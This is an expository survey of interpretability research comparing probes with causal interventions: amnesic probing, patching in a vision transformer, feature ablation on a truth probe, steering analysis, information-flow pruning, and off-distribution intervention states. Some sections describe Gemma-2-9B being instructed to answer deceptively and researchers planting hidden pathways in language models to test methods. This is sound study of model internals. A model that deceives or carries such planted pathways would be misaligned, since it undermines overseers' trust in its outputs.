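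In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations of the language model BERT and measured how its word predictions changed. To erase a property, they trained a linear probe to predict it, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated this with new probes. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, because removing any directions does some damage. They found that a probe's high accuracy on a property did not mean that BERT used the property for its predictions. In later experiments on newer networks, researchers have also read a property from the activations first and then intervened on it.

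### Counting objects in pictures

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with patching in a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and represents each by a list of numbers called a token. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the others, and the network computes its answer from CLS at the end. They trained a 12-layer network to count black squares and rectangles in simple pictures of one to ten objects, until it made no mistakes on the training or test sets.

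For patching, they paired a picture of two objects, A and B, with a copy that had B removed. They then moved tokens between the two runs, one layer at a time. The probes predicted the number of objects from a single token.

| Token | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object A | middle | poorly | yes |
| Object A | final | over 90% accuracy | no |
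| CLS | middle | over 90% accuracy | no |
| CLS | final | over 90% accuracy | yes |

In the middle layers, the count can already be decoded from CLS, but replacing CLS there has little effect on the output. The object tokens can still pass information to CLS afterwards, so later layers correct the replacement. After the last layer, the network computes its output from CLS alone, so the object tokens can't affect it, however much information they contain. The network's design guarantees this, but not their lack of effect shortly before the end.

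The middle-layer result for object A is the most surprising. A is in the same place in both pictures, yet moving its token from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse patch changed it from 2 to 1. An activation can only transmit a difference it contains, and the two versions of the token differ only because B is present in one picture, so the token must carry some information related to B. The probe had the harder task of naming the exact count, from one to ten, with a linear rule learned from about 750 pictures.

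Patching between pictures with more objects also suggests that the token carries only a rough signal. When Huang and Chang moved the rectangle's token from a three-object picture into a picture with only the rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2 at two middle layers but never reached 3. They report the same general pattern in 20 pairs of pictures, all with one network on one artificial task.

### Taking a truth probe apart

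In *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues studied which parts of a successful probe a language model's output depends on. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and had it label factual statements "True" or "False". Their probe was a direction in the layer 20 activations that separates true from false statements almost perfectly.

A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, split the activations into 16,384 features. One ranking ordered the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and another by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 in the two rankings shared 12 features. Chance would give fewer than one, so the rankings are related, but most of the 100 features closest to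 the probe are not among the 100 to which the answer is most sensitive.

They then ablated different sets of features. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing sets of the same size that ranked high only on the probe's list changed about 6%, and removing random sets changed about 1%. The gap was smaller when they chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then changed 12.2% of the answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes were not a sign of general breakdown.

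A further comparison uses 16 features in every set. One set is chosen by how much each feature contributes to the probe's reading in practice, which depends on how strongly the feature is active as well as its alignment with the probe.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
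| Closest alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity of the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

These results are more favorable to probes than the paper's title suggests. The most effective set came from the probe, and removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers. The failure is limited to judging features by the geometry of the probe's weights. A feature can align closely with the probe but almost never be active, so removing it does little. Tiwari and colleagues caution that nearly all of their evidence comes from one model, one layer and one task.

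### Why a readable direction may have no effect

Whether intervening along a probe's direction changes the output can depend as much on how the probe was trained as on what the network contains. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares ordinary least-squares probes with ridge probes, which penalise large weights. On the language model Llama-2-7B, intervening along the least-squares direction left the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The best ridge probe reduced it to 7.1. A direction trained to have the right effect did only slightly better, at 6.4.

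Testing on new data would have shown the problem with the least-squares probe on Llama, because its reading error rose from 0.05 in training to 0.38 on new data. The same check would have missed the problem in a second test, on a hidden Markov model (a random process with unobserved states). There the least-squares probe was about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on new data, yet intervening along its direction still had virtually no effect. Choosing the most accurate probe can therefore mean choosing one that is useless for intervention.

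Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain such failures by splitting the effect of a small push along a direction into three factors. Let v be the push, J the matrix that converts changes in the activation into changes in the scores of possible next words, and r a list that marks the words expressing a concept. The change in the concept's probability is approximately

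σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, is small if later layers hardly react to the push. Responsiveness, the second, is small if the words for the concept are very unlikely in the context. The third, alignment, is negative if the push favours the wrong words, so pushing along a concept's direction can make the concept less likely.

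Across four language models, capacity was concentrated in a small part of the activation space. The median effective number of directions ranged from 23 to 47, about 1% of the total. These directions varied with the context, so whether an activation is "used" can depend on the text the model is processing. A probe can pick up information outside these directions because it is only required to find information.

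### Using measured information to choose interventions

Even though observed information can differ this much from causal effect, measuring it would still be useful if it only helped narrow down which interventions to test. In a brain, researchers can record from many places but intervene in only a few, and even an artificial network has too many possible combinations of interventions to test them all.

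Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, tested this on small networks whose decisions were biased with respect to a protected attribute such as sex. Despite its name, their "M-information flow" is an observational measure, unlike Ay and Polani's. For a message M, such as the correct label or the protected attribute, the flow at a neuron V is

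max I(M; V | V′)

where V′ ranges over all sets of neurons in the same layer, including the empty set. The flow on a connection is this value multiplied by the size of the connection's weight.

The conditioning is meant to detect messages split across connections, for example when one connection carries the exclusive-or of M and a random bit Z, and another carries Z. The measure counts both connections as carrying the message, although the second would carry the same bit whatever M was. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover prove in *How else can we define Information Flow in Neural Circuits?* that any observational measure that always traces an unbroken path for the message will sometimes include a connection that M does not affect.

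The pruning study gives two further counterexamples. A neuron can contain a lot of information about the protected attribute but have outgoing weights that are all zero, so removing it does not change the output. Conversely, a neuron with no information about M can act as a gate that controls whether information about M reaches the output.

To see how often this matters, Venkatesh and colleagues trained 100 networks on each dataset, removed connections one at a time and recorded the change in accuracy and bias. They measured bias by how much the output revealed about the protected attribute. The table shows the correlation between a connection's measured flow and the change after its removal. A value of −1 would mean that flow predicted the size of the drop perfectly.

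| Data and network | Layer of connections | Label flow and accuracy | Attribute flow and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, one hidden layer | first | −0.35 | −0.47 |
| | last | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| Census incomes, one hidden layer | first | −0.77 | −0.52 |
| | last | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Census incomes, two hidden layers | first | −0.57 | −0.62 |
| | second | −0.51 | −0.48 |
| | last | −0.04 | −0.10 |
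| Handwritten digits, five hidden layers | all five reported | −0.19 to +0.03 | −0.09 to +0.12 |

Flow predicted the effect of removing a connection moderately well in the early layers of tiny networks and hardly at all in the deepest network. The best correlation, −0.77, accounts for only about 60% of the variation. Part of the correlation may come from the weights, because the measure multiplies by the weight and removing a connection with a larger weight has a larger effect. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that the digit networks have so many connections that removing any one has little effect.

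The measure did better at choosing what to remove. On the artificial data, they gradually weakened the parts with the most information about the attribute relative to the label. Bias fell by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2. Choosing parts by the opposite ratio increased bias. In a test on the census data, random choices gave results between those of the two strategies. They answer yes to the question in their title, which seems fair for suggesting candidates, but the correlations are too low for the measure to replace the intervention itself.

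The three-factor analysis of language models also supports combining the two kinds of evidence. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to directions with high capacity, median steering success improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while concept detection accuracy fell by only 3%. Most of the information was therefore available in directions that also affected the output, but ordinary probe training did not favor them.

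### States the network never reaches

An objection much like the one about stamped circles applies to interventions. In the example above, H and R are always equal, so patching H alone creates a combination of values that no picture produces. Patching a complete bottleneck with its values from a real input avoids this, because the rest of the computation then proceeds as it would for that input. But such a patch only reproduces the network's answer for that input, which the experimenter already knew.

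Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how an unnatural state can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. One unit in their example computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The natural states for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs 0 for all four. A common way to turn a B state into an A state is to add the difference between the class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, which is enough by itself to change the network's answer to A. Because this change goes through a pathway that no natural input uses, it doesn't show what makes the network answer A on natural inputs.

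They found that three common kinds of intervention shift activations away from their natural distribution, but argue that many of these shifts are harmless because they don't change what later layers compute. As a partial remedy, they add a training term that pulls the altered activations towards natural ones with the same properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this term a small weight brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without reducing the intervention's accuracy. They warn that keeping activations closer to natural ones lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

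Nobody normally knows which interventions succeed for the right reason. To study how often hidden pathways cause problems in real models, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted their own pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on every normal prompt in the test. Switching them off after an intervention showed whether its success had depended on them.

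The results were worst for distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that swapping values along it produces the predicted answers. On one task, the models had to continue phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". With the more easily detectable kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of the method's successes on this task came mainly through that pathway, which the model itself never used. Distance from natural activations did not help identify these misleading successes, because they tended to be closer to natural activations than the real successes were.

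A better test examines what happens after the intervention. Liu and Chen rerun the model while keeping each later neuron within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the decision disappears. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended on activity outside this range. The exception was a search that deliberately excluded the most important natural directions. About 30% of its successes on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B appeared to depend on such activity.

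This is encouraging for ordinary patching, but the check can miss nearly all misleading successes of one kind. In the models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of misleading successes when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. Patching part of a layer can produce such combinations. The check can also overestimate a pathway's importance, or miss it, if later parts of the model compensate for the restriction.

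Anyone who claims to have found the model's own mechanism has to rule out that the intervention works through an unusual route. This may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model's answers.

### What information did the activation carry?

Even a natural intervention with a large effect doesn't show what information the activation carries. Huang and Chang point out that patching can't show whether a token carries reliable information about the task or passes on some intermediate signal. Object A's token might have represented "two objects", "another object somewhere" or something with no simple description.

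When Gemma was told to deceive, removing its truth features changed 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and factual accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These changes fit a simpler explanation than a deception mechanism, namely that the features supply evidence for answering "True". Removing a deception mechanism would be expected to make the answers more honest.

The usual reply is to choose a source and target that differ in only one property. If the output follows that property across many pairs, the activation must carry information about it, or about something that changed with it. Testing several values of the property makes the test stricter. For example, the test with three-object pictures ruled out an exact count in the rectangle's token. A probe can suggest which property to vary when patching.

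Distributed alignment search makes the hypothesis more explicit. The researcher writes a small causal model of the task, with variables such as "the subject is plural", and searches for a part of the activation that behaves like each variable when its value is swapped. However, Grant and colleagues cite a result by Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible nonlinear search can match a network to any causal model. A successful match is therefore informative only if the search was restricted enough that it could have failed.
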